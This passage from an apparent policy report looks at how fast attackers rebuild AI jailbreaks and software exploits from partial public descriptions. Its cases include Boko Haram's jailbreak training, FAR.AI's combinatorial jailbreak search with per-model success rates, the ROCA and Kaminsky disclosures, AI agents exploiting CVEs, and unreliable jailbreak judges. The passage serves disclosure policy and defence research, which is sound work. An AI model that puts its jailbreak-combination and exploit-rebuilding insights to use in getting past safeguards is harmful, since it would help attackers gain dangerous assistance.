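Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) comes closest to giving a time from description to wider use. In November 2025, the company described how a suspected state-sponsored group used AI to carry out largely autonomous hacking. By September 2026, it had found the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

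This isn't evidence that attackers took ten months to rebuild the attack from Anthropic's account, because Anthropic doesn't say that they had read it. Anthropic does say that public tools such as PentAGI give anyone who downloads them much of the same set-up, which suggests copying. Some attackers may also have reached the same approach independently as models improved. The technique that spread was also a way of organising AI agents rather than a jailbreak.

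The attackers in Anthropic's cases mostly used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving a Fable or Mythos model was illicit distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Attackers may prefer easier targets to rebuilding attacks on the best-defended models. But they also had little time to use Fable 5, which was publicly available for only a few days in June and then from July 1, and the cases ended in August. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they are not a representative sample of misuse.

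More fundamentally, a company can report only on the attackers it catches on its own services, so reports like these leave out what people do with downloaded models.

### Training inside Boko Haram

A July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members of the terrorist group Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, former members of one faction described repeated visits by foreign jihadist trainers between 2023 and 2025. The trainers brought laptops and explained how to write prompts and jailbreak models. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. Chow (2026) reported in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* that the group was using AI as recently as mid-2025.

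After the training sessions, users could still ask the trainers for help when a model refused a request, and they switched accounts if one was blocked or became risky. Both main factions set up specialist AI units. Ordinary fighters generally had no access to the tools and passed their questions to commanders or these units.

The fighters probably copied or adapted what the trainers showed them. Neither HSToday nor Chow reports whether the trainers handed out fixed prompts or taught a general method, or how the trainers learned to jailbreak models. The trainers could have copied prompts from a forum, rebuilt attacks from published descriptions, or worked them out by trial and error.

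People often pass on tacit knowledge by coaching in person, so the coaching here suggests that many of these fighters would have struggled with a written description alone. This is only partly reassuring, because an organisation that pools its questions needs only a few people who can jailbreak a model.

The interviews are also limited evidence. Former members were recalling events up to several years old, and some of their requests were for general information that may not have needed a jailbreak. They described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks, but Juelich did not measure how much AI had contributed. She did not test whether the same methods would work against the latest safeguards either.

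None of these sources documents an attacker rebuilding a jailbreak from an abstract description. This could easily have happened without appearing in them, because forum posts and company logs would not show what the attacker had read.

### New combinations of known techniques

Researchers provide the clearest example of people turning published ideas into new attacks. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical paper behind FAR.AI's ranking of model safeguards, Timm, Struppek and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak techniques. Most came from research papers, code repositories, social media and forums, and the team developed a few itself. The researchers usually wrote their own version of a published prompt or method, because they expected developers to have blocked the widely shared wording.

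That is close to rebuilding, and these researchers did it routinely. However, they were professionals, some of their sources gave full prompts, and they don't report how long each technique took to build. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says that a person could find the parts of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes with a simple search, but that doesn't include the time needed to make them work.

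The 67 techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues had software pick 1,000 largely at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. The team tried all 1,500 on a few requests and ran only the promising ones on the full set of 360, which covered five areas of threat: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and hacking. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area.

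| Target model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average tries per success, random | Average tries per success, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | 16 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | 56 | 2.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Unknown | Unknown |

The true counts may be higher. When people checked a sample of answers, the automated judges had missed 23.6% of the successes and wrongly passed only 2.3% of the failures. The researchers did not check whether the dangerous answers were correct, so a universal jailbreak here is one that got detailed, relevant help that may have contained mistakes.

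One more abstract description would add little for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because an attacker with software like FAR.AI's toolkit could find a universal jailbreak by trying a few dozen random combinations of known techniques. Timm and colleagues put the average cost at about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, but both figures assume access to the toolkit, and someone without it would first have to build one.

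Knowing which techniques to use helps a great deal. The expert and the software chose from the same 67 techniques, but the expert's combinations succeeded 12 times as often on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. The expert relied on a small set of effective techniques and left out many that made no difference or reduced success. A publication that names the effective techniques gives readers part of this advantage, which is another case of Bostrom's attention hazard. Readers would still lack the expert's experience of which techniques work well together.

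The known techniques were not enough against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in this test, but some combination of them might still work. Even if three in every 1,000 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would include no working ones about 5% of the time. At that rate, 100 million combinations would contain 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, such as UK AISI's boundary point attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a separate universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

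A new description could matter much more for these two models. Suppose it explains a technique that attackers can add to any existing combination, doubling the number of possible attacks. If the technique has no effect, the share of attacks that work stays the same and attackers gain nothing. If it supplies what the other techniques lacked, that share could rise from almost zero to a level where a small search finds a working attack. A researcher deciding how much to publish should therefore test the attack on the best-defended models, because success on a weak one is weak evidence of what the description would add.

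### Independent discovery as the control

A fast rebuild counts against publishing only if attackers would not have found the attack as soon without the description. For a single attacker, the relevant figure is:

time gained = time to find the attack independently − time to rebuild it from the description

Suppose an attacker rebuilds a jailbreak two days after its description is published. If the attacker would otherwise have found the attack three days after publication, the description saves one day. If finding it would have taken 200 days, the description saves 198. The rebuild takes two days in both cases, so its speed alone doesn't measure how much time the description saves.

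How long an attacker takes to find a jailbreak independently depends on what they want from the model. Davies reported that UK AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak a model for most kinds of harmful content but 5 hours for biological misuse. A published description might save a beginner far more time than that.

FAR.AI's random search is a useful approximation of a control group because the software used no judgement about which techniques worked. It still found 81 universal jailbreaks across the two weaker models. But the search started from techniques that other people had published, so it can help estimate what one more description adds, but not how well attackers would have done if nobody had published anything.

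Similar discoveries by different people are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers rather than academic papers, and 19 used some form of cipher. That many could mean that testers often find cipher attacks on their own, but some may have started from academic papers, which had described encoding attacks by 2024. Pliny's attack is better evidence of independent discovery because it appeared before Barton-Cooper's description of a similar one.

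People also find an attack sooner when more of them are searching. If one person would need 300 days on average, then 100 equally capable people searching independently should have their first success after about three days, assuming each has the same chance every day. But the first person to find the attack may tell nobody, while a public description reaches everyone at once. Early independent discovery therefore makes a description less harmful only if the discovery would also have spread, or if most of the people who would misuse the attack would have found it themselves.

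Developers may have the data to estimate the rate of independent discovery. Suppose three unconnected people privately reported the same attack in the 60 days before publication, or one every 20 days. If someone then rebuilt it from the description in five days, publication would have brought the next discovery forward by about 15 days on average. The true figure could be smaller, because others may have found the attack without reporting it.

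Outsiders can't currently compare rebuild times with the rate of independent discovery. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the confidentiality agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes cover everything researchers submit. They propose an independent clearing house that would publish aggregate figures on how frequent and severe jailbreaks are and how long developers take to fix them. If it also counted how often unconnected people had reported the same attack before its publication, researchers could make the comparison.

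## The record in software security and cryptography

For decades, security researchers have announced flaws while withholding the methods, and some of those cases have exact dates for both the announcement and the first working attack rebuilt from it. Nobody has to judge whether an attack on an encryption key worked, either, because it recovers the secret or fails.

### ROCA

The best-documented rebuild concerns RSA, a system for encrypting messages and signing documents. An RSA public key contains a large number *N*, the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. Anyone who works out the primes from *N* can read the owner's messages and forge their signature. This calculation is believed to be infeasible for a properly made 2,048-bit key.

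On October 16, 2017, Nemec, Sys and three colleagues announced that millions of RSA keys were weak because a software library from the chipmaker Infineon had generated their primes badly. They withheld their paper, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, until a conference two weeks later so that people had time to replace their keys. The paper estimated that the flaw, later known as ROCA, affected at least tens of millions of devices, including identity cards, passports and security tokens.

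The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange decided to rebuild the attack instead of waiting. By their account in *Reconstructing ROCA* (2017), they had the main ideas within a day. Within a week, working part-time, they sent the discoverers attack software that ran faster than the discoverers' own. They don't give the day they started, but they had already exchanged emails with the discoverers before returning to the problem on October 20, so the faster software existed by about October 26, several days before the conference opened.

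Some of what they used came from the announcement, and some was already public.

| Source | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| A tool for testing keys, with its source code | The pattern in the weak keys |
| The title of the withheld paper | The family of methods that the attack used |
| The stated costs of the attack | A speed to beat, but no clue to the method |
| Public keys on the internet | The particular number behind the pattern |
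| A 2016 paper by an overlapping team | A narrower range for the primes, which made the attack faster |
| The discoverers' replies to emails | Confirmation of several guesses |

The testing tool revealed the most. It let owners check whether a key came from Infineon's library by dividing *N* by small primes and looking at the remainders. Dividing by 11 can leave any of ten remainders for ordinary keys, but only 1 or 10 for Infineon's. Dividing by 37 can leave any of 36 remainders for ordinary keys, but only 1, 10 or 26 for Infineon's.

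Bernstein and Lange noticed that 1, 10 and 26 are the only remainders that powers of 10 leave when divided by 37. Ten leaves 10, a hundred leaves 26, a thousand leaves 1, and the cycle repeats. Multiplying two numbers that leave these remainders gives another number that does, so the simplest explanation was that the library had generated both *p* and *q* to leave one of them.

The title pointed to Coppersmith's method, a known way to find a prime factor of *N* from partial information, such as the factor's remainder after division by a large enough number. Someone who knew the literature could see from the title how the remainders might be used. The title alone was a level 2 description, but the tool's code revealed much of the mechanism, so the announcement as a whole was closer to level 3.

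The day after their first findings, Bernstein and Lange emailed the discoverers with a simpler guess, that the library took powers of a single number and kept the remainders after dividing by the product of many small primes. The discoverers confirmed it but revealed nothing more. On October 20, Bernstein and Lange downloaded public keys and kept those that passed the tool's tests. When they divided these keys by the product of five small primes, they found only six different remainders, all matching powers of 65537. They would have seen 72 if the patterns for the separate primes had been unrelated.

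This is the structure that Nemec and colleagues had found:

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

Here *M* is the product of the first several primes, "mod" means the remainder after division, and the attacker doesn't know *k* or *a*. In a 512-bit RSA key, each prime has 256 bits, but the formula leaves only 99 bits of uncertainty.

An attacker could try each possible power of 65537 and use Coppersmith's method to find the rest of the prime, but there were far too many powers to try. Bernstein and Lange realised that the method needs only about 512 bits of information, while *M* has about 970 bits for a 2,048-bit key. They could therefore replace *M* with one of its smaller divisors, which left fewer powers to try. Too small a divisor would have made each try much slower, so they looked for a compromise. The discoverers had used the same idea.

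The discoverers helped in their replies, though probably not much. They confirmed that the first attack script worked on real Infineon keys and that *M* included the prime 701, which the script already assumed. They also pointed out the 2016 paper, which led to a further speed-up, but the main ideas were in place by then. "Within a day" is therefore a fair measure of how much the announcement revealed, while "within a week" includes some help from the discoverers.

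Bernstein and Lange concluded that the released information was the critical information in the paper. It would have been hard to withhold, since a test for weak keys has to contain the pattern that makes them weak. Defenders of AI models face a similar problem if they share a detector for a class of attacks, because an attacker can learn from what it checks for.

Rebuilding the attack did not make it free to use. Estonia, whose national identity cards contained the weak keys, began blocking them on November 3, 18 days after the announcement. If an attacker had finished rebuilding the attack on October 26, eight days of exposure would have remained. By the discoverers' figures, breaking one 2,048-bit key takes up to 100 years on a single processor core and half that on average. Doing it in eight days would need about 2,300 cores:

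50 years × 365 days ÷ 8 days ≈ 2,300

Bernstein and Lange expected further speed-ups and considered the official estimate of €80,000 per card thousands of times too high. The attack still required a lot of computing power, whereas a rebuilt jailbreak costs almost nothing to run.

Bernstein and Lange, who did the rebuilding, knew the relevant mathematics well enough to recognise a method from a title. The same clues would have meant little to most programmers, so the case gives a lower limit on rebuild time rather than an estimate for a typical attacker. Their best guess was that serious attackers had found the flaw years earlier, but they offered no direct evidence.

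### The Kaminsky flaw

Dan Kaminsky disclosed much less in 2008, and the details stayed secret for longer. He had found a serious flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. The flaw let an attacker trick a DNS server into storing a false address, so that people who typed a bank's domain name arrived at an impostor's site.

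On July 8, 2008, after months of secret work with Kaminsky, several major software makers released patches at the same time. Kaminsky announced that the flaw existed and explained what attackers could do with it, but withheld the method until a talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 6. He asked other researchers not to speculate publicly in the meantime.

Experts already knew that an attacker could send a server forged answers. Each answer had to carry the right identification number, one of 65,536, and an attacker who failed usually had to wait before trying again. Kaminsky had found a way to try again at once. The patch left that trick in place but made servers vary a second number, the port from which they sent their questions, so that an attacker might have to guess among as many as four billion combinations (65,536 × 65,536). Bernstein had built this defence into his own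 DNS software years before. Anyone studying the patch could see that the attack involved guessing, but not what was new about it.

The details stayed out of public view for 13 days. On July 21, the security researcher Thomas Dullien, known as Halvar Flake, published a largely correct guess, although he had little experience with network protocols. The security firm Matasano, whose staff had learned the details from Kaminsky, then posted a full explanation. Matasano quickly removed the post, but others had already copied it. By July 23, H D Moore and a colleague had released a working exploit for Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing security.

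A correct public guess came 13 days after the release of a patch and a description barely above level 1. A working public exploit followed two days later, but by then its makers had a full explanation (level 4). The 13 days may overstate how hard the flaw was to work out, because others could have done so sooner and kept quiet, at Kaminsky's request or for worse reasons.

Matasano's post mattered because it confirmed a guess. Without it, researchers might have had to test several theories. In late July, attackers used the flaw against an AT&T server and redirected some users at Moore's employer. Many servers were still unpatched, so Kaminsky's plan had helped most in the months before July 8, while software makers were preparing the patches.

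### Patches as descriptions

Most patches reveal more than Kaminsky's did. Suppose a program accepts a name of any length, and a name longer than 100 characters lets an attacker take control. The patch adds a line that rejects longer names. Even if the vendor described the problem only as "a security issue", anyone who compares the old and new versions learns what triggers the flaw (the mechanism, level 3) and exactly where it is in the code.

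This works even when the vendor releases a program without its source code. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues built software that compared the unpatched and patched versions of a program, found the check the patch had added and calculated an input that would fail it. They tried this on five Microsoft programs and generated exploits within minutes of having the patch. Some of those exploits only made a program crash, which is much easier than taking control of it.

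Attackers can learn about a flaw from the patch that fixes it, then exploit it against users who haven't installed the patch. With open-source software they can start earlier, since developers often publish the corrected code before most users receive an update. Language models help attackers do this, as Bagnall noted about Samba.

### AI agents and known vulnerabilities

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, an early experiment with AI agents, Richard Fang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a public description of a software flaw helps an agent exploit it. (This is not the Fang who led the work on Jailbreak Foundry.) They tested an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. When given each flaw's description from the CVE list, a public catalogue that identifies the affected software and usually the type of flaw, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%).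 Without the descriptions, it exploited only one (7%).

With only 15 flaws, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98% with descriptions, and from almost zero to 32% without them. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Memorization is a poor explanation too, because the agent exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended.

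The stronger objection is that the agent may have copied existing exploits, using the description only to work out what to search for. Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, pointed out in April 2024 that the agent could search the web and that working exploits for many of the flaws were easy to find there. Outsiders couldn't check whether the agent had copied them, because Fang's team described its method but withheld the agent's instructions at OpenAI's request.

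*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) later tested agents on many more flaws, using 1,507 known ones from 188 open-source projects. An agent receives a short description of a flaw and the unpatched source code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw in the unpatched version but not in the patched one. The best agent in the first tests succeeded on 11.9% of the flaws. Less than a year later, in April 2026, Anthropic reported 83.1% for a model called Claude Mythos Preview, working from the same descriptions.

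CyberGym requires only an input that triggers the flaw, which may do no more than crash the program. In a harder test, Anthropic gave the same model 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model picked out 40 as exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Its success rate over the whole list was therefore above 20% but well below 83%.

Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, had agents rebuild vulnerable software and then exploit it, starting from the CVE entry and other public information they could gather. The agents succeeded with 428 of 841 recent flaws (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. Weiss and Khayet (2025), in *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?*, reported that their system needed 10 to 15 minutes and about a dollar for each working exploit. It used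 the patch as well as the description, and tested each exploit on both the vulnerable and the patched version to rule out false successes.

These times are in the same range as the 28.2 minutes in Jailbreak Foundry, where agents had equally quick feedback. The exploit agents had less to read than a full research paper, but they could inspect the flawed code itself.

### How soon attackers exploit new flaws

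Laboratory times don't show how soon criminals attack. Security companies estimate this by comparing the date of a patch or announcement with the first evidence of an attack. Google-owned Mandiant, in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), estimated that the average time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 days in 2023.

Faster rebuilding can explain only part of that fall. Of the 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant studied for 2023, attackers had used 97 before a patch existed. Those attackers had found the flaw themselves or got it from someone who had, so they could not have started from a patch or public description.

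VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, found evidence of exploitation for 884 additional flaws in 2025. In about 29% of them, the attacks began on or before the day the CVE entry appeared, compared with about 24% in 2024. A CVE entry cannot have caused attacks that began before it appeared, although the flaw may already have become public in some other way.

A shorter average time to exploit could mean that publishing descriptions has become more dangerous, as news reports often conclude, but it could equally mean that attackers depend less on what others publish. The average can't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for withholding a method. The figures also leave out flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, which are the great majority, so they don't measure how likely a given description is to lead to an attack.

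### The December 2026 cryptography statement

In December 2026, AI companies and the US government disclosed cryptographic weaknesses with almost no technical detail. On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

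That is level 1, apart from a few exclusions. The companies ruled out the new US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. They also ruled out any connection with Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind those standards.

The practical advice revealed more. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of the most sensitive US systems which algorithms to look for and which to use instead. It flagged every elliptic curve (the mathematical basis of a common alternative to RSA) except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521, but still accepted P-384 and RSA as temporary measures. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, published the same day, cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred from the list that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than expected. These include P-256 and Curve25519,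 which secure a large share of internet connections.

Inferring a new attack from the NSA's list is like inferring a vulnerability from a patch, but the evidence was weaker. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident in this inference because earlier NSA guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA. If the agency would have published the same list anyway, the list is not evidence of a new attack. Hurst thought the public wording could not settle which reading was right.

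Over the next three days, more specific claims appeared, some of them conflicting. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reported that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, added that a reliable source had described P-256 as broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from everyone else. By December 5, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, had heard that a new algorithm reduced the security of an *N*-bit elliptic curve from *N*/2 bits to *N*/3, and that RSA's security was unchanged.

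Each bit of security doubles the work an attacker must do. If the rumour is correct, a 256-bit curve falls from 128 bits to about 85, and an attack needs roughly seven trillion times less work:

2^(128 − 85.3) ≈ 7 × 10¹²

Cook estimated that the energy to break one key would still cost around $100 million, with a plausible range from $10 million to $1 billion. A 384-bit curve would have the 128 bits of security that people had expected from a 256-bit one.

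Nobody appears to have rebuilt the method in public. On December 4, int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) found no public paper explaining the weakness, only hints and second-hand reports. Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) reports that the US government was still refusing to identify the affected encryption on December 7.

So within days outsiders had a plausible but unconfirmed idea of where the weakness was, but no public explanation of how it worked. In ROCA, locating the weakness helped reveal how to exploit it, because the pattern in the keys led straight to a known method. Here, knowing that a 256-bit curve is weaker than expected still leaves a mathematician with a problem that experts had studied for decades without finding a better general attack. The rumoured *N*/3 could be the more useful clue, since it would let a searcher rule out approaches that couldn't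 achieve it. Less than a week is also far too short to conclude that the method is hard to rebuild.

The companies' own account gives reason to doubt that secrecy will last, because two laboratories separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies don't say that both found the same weakness, but a third laboratory with a similarly capable model might find one without any clue. Anthropic and OpenAI note that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too. They are also strengthening their models' safeguards against helping to develop such attacks, which could slow an outsider who relies on those models.

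The method would have to remain secret for months to protect everyone. According to int08h, Google's Chrome browser plans to stop trusting P-256 keys held by certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities, on March 15, 2027, 103 days after the first announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Updates can't protect encrypted messages that an attacker recorded years ago, just as they can't reach an AI model that someone has already downloaded. The attacker can decrypt those messages whenever the method becomes available.

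### What carries over to jailbreaks

The lesson most applicable to jailbreaks is that how much a description reveals depends on everything published with it. The ROCA discoverers withheld their paper, but the testing tool revealed the pattern. The NSA named no broken algorithm, but people could try to infer one from its list of replacements. A jailbreak researcher who withholds the prompts can still reveal a lot by publishing a table of success rates by model, a harmless sample or the rule a new filter applies.

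Having a guess confirmed may help as much as getting a clue. Dullien's guess became far more useful once somebody who knew the answer confirmed it, and Bernstein and Lange could check their ideas with the discoverers. Jailbreakers rarely need such help because they can test a guess on the target model. Secrecy should therefore usually protect a jailbreak less well than it protected the DNS flaw.

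The main difference between a software flaw and a jailbreak is that the flaw sits in particular lines of code. An agent can read those lines and test them on a private copy without the vendor noticing. A CVE description directs the agent to them, which may be why removing it hurt GPT-4's performance so much. A jailbreak description covers a range of possible messages, and an attacker on a hosted model has to try them where the developer can watch. This makes the search less precise and riskier for the attacker, but it may also be easier, since many different messages can work while an exploit usually has to meet exact conditions.

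Jailbreaks also have no patch in the software sense. A developer who retrains a hosted model or adds a classifier publishes no new code, so attackers can't compare it with the old code, which is the comparison that reveals the most about software flaws. They can still test which requests the model has started to refuse. Users can't be as sure of the fix as they would be of a software patch, because a change that blocks the original jailbreak may not stop a version rebuilt with different wording.

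## Rebuilt attacks that fail, and how fast developers respond

A rebuilt jailbreak can run without errors and produce a long, compliant answer that is useless to the attacker. Counting such an answer as a success makes the rebuild time look shorter than it is.

### A result that did not replicate

In 2023, researchers reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. They printed the beginning of an answer that appeared to give instructions for making a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the result and got answers that were mostly empty or incoherent. Even the full answers contained nothing that would help someone make explosives. The translation got GPT-4 to respond, but seemed to reduce its ability to give a useful answer.

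Souly and colleagues blamed judges that count any answer without a refusal as a success. Their own scoring method, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages two ratings, each between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

Five people rated 1,361 answers. On average, a simple search for refusal phrases scored the answers 0.48 higher than these people did, while StrongREJECT scored them 0.01 higher.

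The researchers then re-tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, using 313 requests. Only two jailbreaks averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o, and most scored well below the figures in their original papers. Choosing the best jailbreak for each request raised the average to at least 0.95 on every model, so the collection was dangerous even though most of its attacks were weak.

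Those models are now old, but the translation result has held up on others. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried translation into Scots Gaelic and three other languages on three small downloadable models. The success rate was 96.0% when measured by a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a model applied the StrongREJECT criteria. In 31 of 50 final answers, one target simply translated the request back into English, which is clearly not a successful attack. The 2.7% may still be too low, because nobody checked this version of the StrongREJECT judge against human ratings.

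Judges can also be too strict and count a working rebuild as a failure. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human votes on 596 answers. A specialised classifier identified 97% of the real successes, while three general-purpose models identified between 6% and 65%. If half of the answers were real successes, the measured success rate would be about 58% with the classifier and about 3% or 4% with the strictest model.

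*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that automated judges did little better than chance on the output of jailbroken models. People checked 6,642 answers that one judge had marked as harmful and, by the paper's counts, found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) The comparison with chance somewhat understates the judges' accuracy, because answers that one judge had misclassified were likely to be misclassified by others. The judges' errors are still a serious problem for attacks that make thousands of attempts and stop at the first apparent success, since that success may be one of those errors.

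### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model can give a specific, convincing answer that is wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues tested for this in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) using harmless questions with known answers, because checking dangerous instructions takes expertise. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, applied eight jailbreaks, and marked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, which triggered the model's existing safety training.

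The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's accuracy that the attack destroys:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

Refusals don't count towards the second figure, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers that the attacker gets.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. The most damaging attack, in which a second model repeatedly rewrote the prompt, cut this to about 8%, a tax (the share of normal accuracy lost) of 91%. Many-shot jailbreaking did little damage. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the tax was at most 26%, although two of the attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time. Across the experiments, an attack's success rate predicted its tax poorly.

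The rewriting attack that did badly here was among the most effective in the StrongREJECT tests. The results differ partly because the two studies used different requests, but a more basic reason is that StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, and a wrong answer can be both. Someone rebuilding an attack who relies on such a score could stop working on it while it still produces confident but wrong answers.

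Jailbreaks reduce performance much less on newer and more capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a May 2026 paper from Anthropic, measured the loss for 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology questions. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with its reasoning set to maximum. UK AISI's boundary point attack reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%.

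Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit when they compared small and large Llama models. The results probably differ partly because most of the 28 jailbreaks disguised requests with ciphers, which stronger models are better at decoding. The Anthropic researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that need reasoning than on tasks that need recall. The average loss was 21.8% on the question set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a longer agentic task, the loss was about 40%, even with a version of Opus 4.6 not trained to refuse. Small errors can add up over many steps. If a jailbreak lowers the chance of getting each step right from 95% to 90%, the chance of getting ten steps right falls from 60% to 35%.

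The study covered one company's models and used harmless questions, and most of its jailbreaks could not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. It is still good evidence that someone who rebuilds a jailbreak and gets past a strong model's safeguards will usually get answers close to the model's normal quality, at least to single questions.

### When to stop the clock

Rebuild time should be measured up to the first useful output. The 28.2-minute average in Jailbreak Foundry covers only the time until the program runs and passes its checks. Fang and colleagues then measured success rates, and only two of their 30 rebuilt attacks fell more than ten points short of the published figure. But a close match is limited evidence that an attack produces useful output. If a lenient judge gave the original attack 90%, a faithful copy should also score about 90% with that judge, even if both mostly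 produce nonsense.

The time between getting a working prompt and getting a verified answer depends on how easily the attacker can check answers. Suppose one answer in four is correct. An attacker who wants working code and can test each version in a minute will need about four minutes on average. If each test takes a week in a laboratory, the average is four weeks. The jailbreak took equally long to rebuild in both cases, so a study should report the time to a working prompt and the time to a verified answer separately.

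### Why a rebuild failed

A failed rebuild is evidence that the abstract description kept the attack from being rebuilt only if the original attack worked and the target model has not changed since. To find out why a rebuild failed, a researcher needs the original recipe and a copy of the target model frozen at the time of the original test. The researcher runs the original and rebuilt attacks on the frozen model, then runs the original on the current model, using the same test conditions and a validated judge throughout.

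| Original on the frozen model | Original on the current model | Rebuild on the frozen model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The original was weak, or a lenient judge exaggerated it |
| Works | Fails | Works | The rebuild was good, but the developer has since fixed the model |
| Works | Works or fails | Fails | The description left out something important, or the rebuilder made a mistake |
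| Works | Works | Works | The rebuild was good, and the earlier failure came from the settings, the judge or bad luck |

The researcher can test whether a failure comes from a poor description or a poor rebuilder (the third row) by giving the same description to several people or agents. If they all fail, but others of similar skill succeed with the full method, the description is probably the cause.

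The way a rebuilt attack fails can also suggest whether developers fixed the model or the original attack was weak. A fixed model usually refuses or blocks the request. The Scots Gaelic attack instead got answers that complied with the request but had no useful content, which suggests that the original was weak. Souly and colleagues found what looks more like a fix when they tested an older attack that adds computer-generated text to a request. It worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, and they suspected that developers had trained the newer models against it.

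The persuasion attack from January 2024 is harder to diagnose. Liu and colleagues measured a success rate of 11.1% on eight models, while Nguyen and colleagues got 52.7% on three others with a different implementation. The rate also depends on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a comparison in which the attack scored 0% on every model when judged by a search for refusal phrases, but up to 43% on OpenAI's models under another judge. Without a common test, nobody can tell how far the 11.1% rate reflects a failure to rebuild the attack.

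An attack can also appear to fail because it gets too few tries. Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack led another by 32 points under their original settings, but trailed it by 50 when both were limited to five answers per request. In a small test, a working attack can also fail by chance. One that works on 20% of requests has about an 11% chance of failing on all of the first ten.

Frozen models are hard to obtain when the target runs on a company's servers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded such models partly because companies change or withdraw them without notice. Outsiders can run the full comparison on a downloadable model, but if the attack's details were withheld, they also need the discoverer to share the recipe or run the original attack for them.

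### How quickly a defence can adapt

A successfully rebuilt attack still fails against a hosted model if the developer has already blocked it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well defences could adapt after seeing only a few examples of an attack. The study tried five kinds of defence against six published attack strategies on three models, including GPT-4o. For each strategy, the researchers used a language model to generate 1,000 more attacks in the same style as the examples, then used these to adapt each defence.

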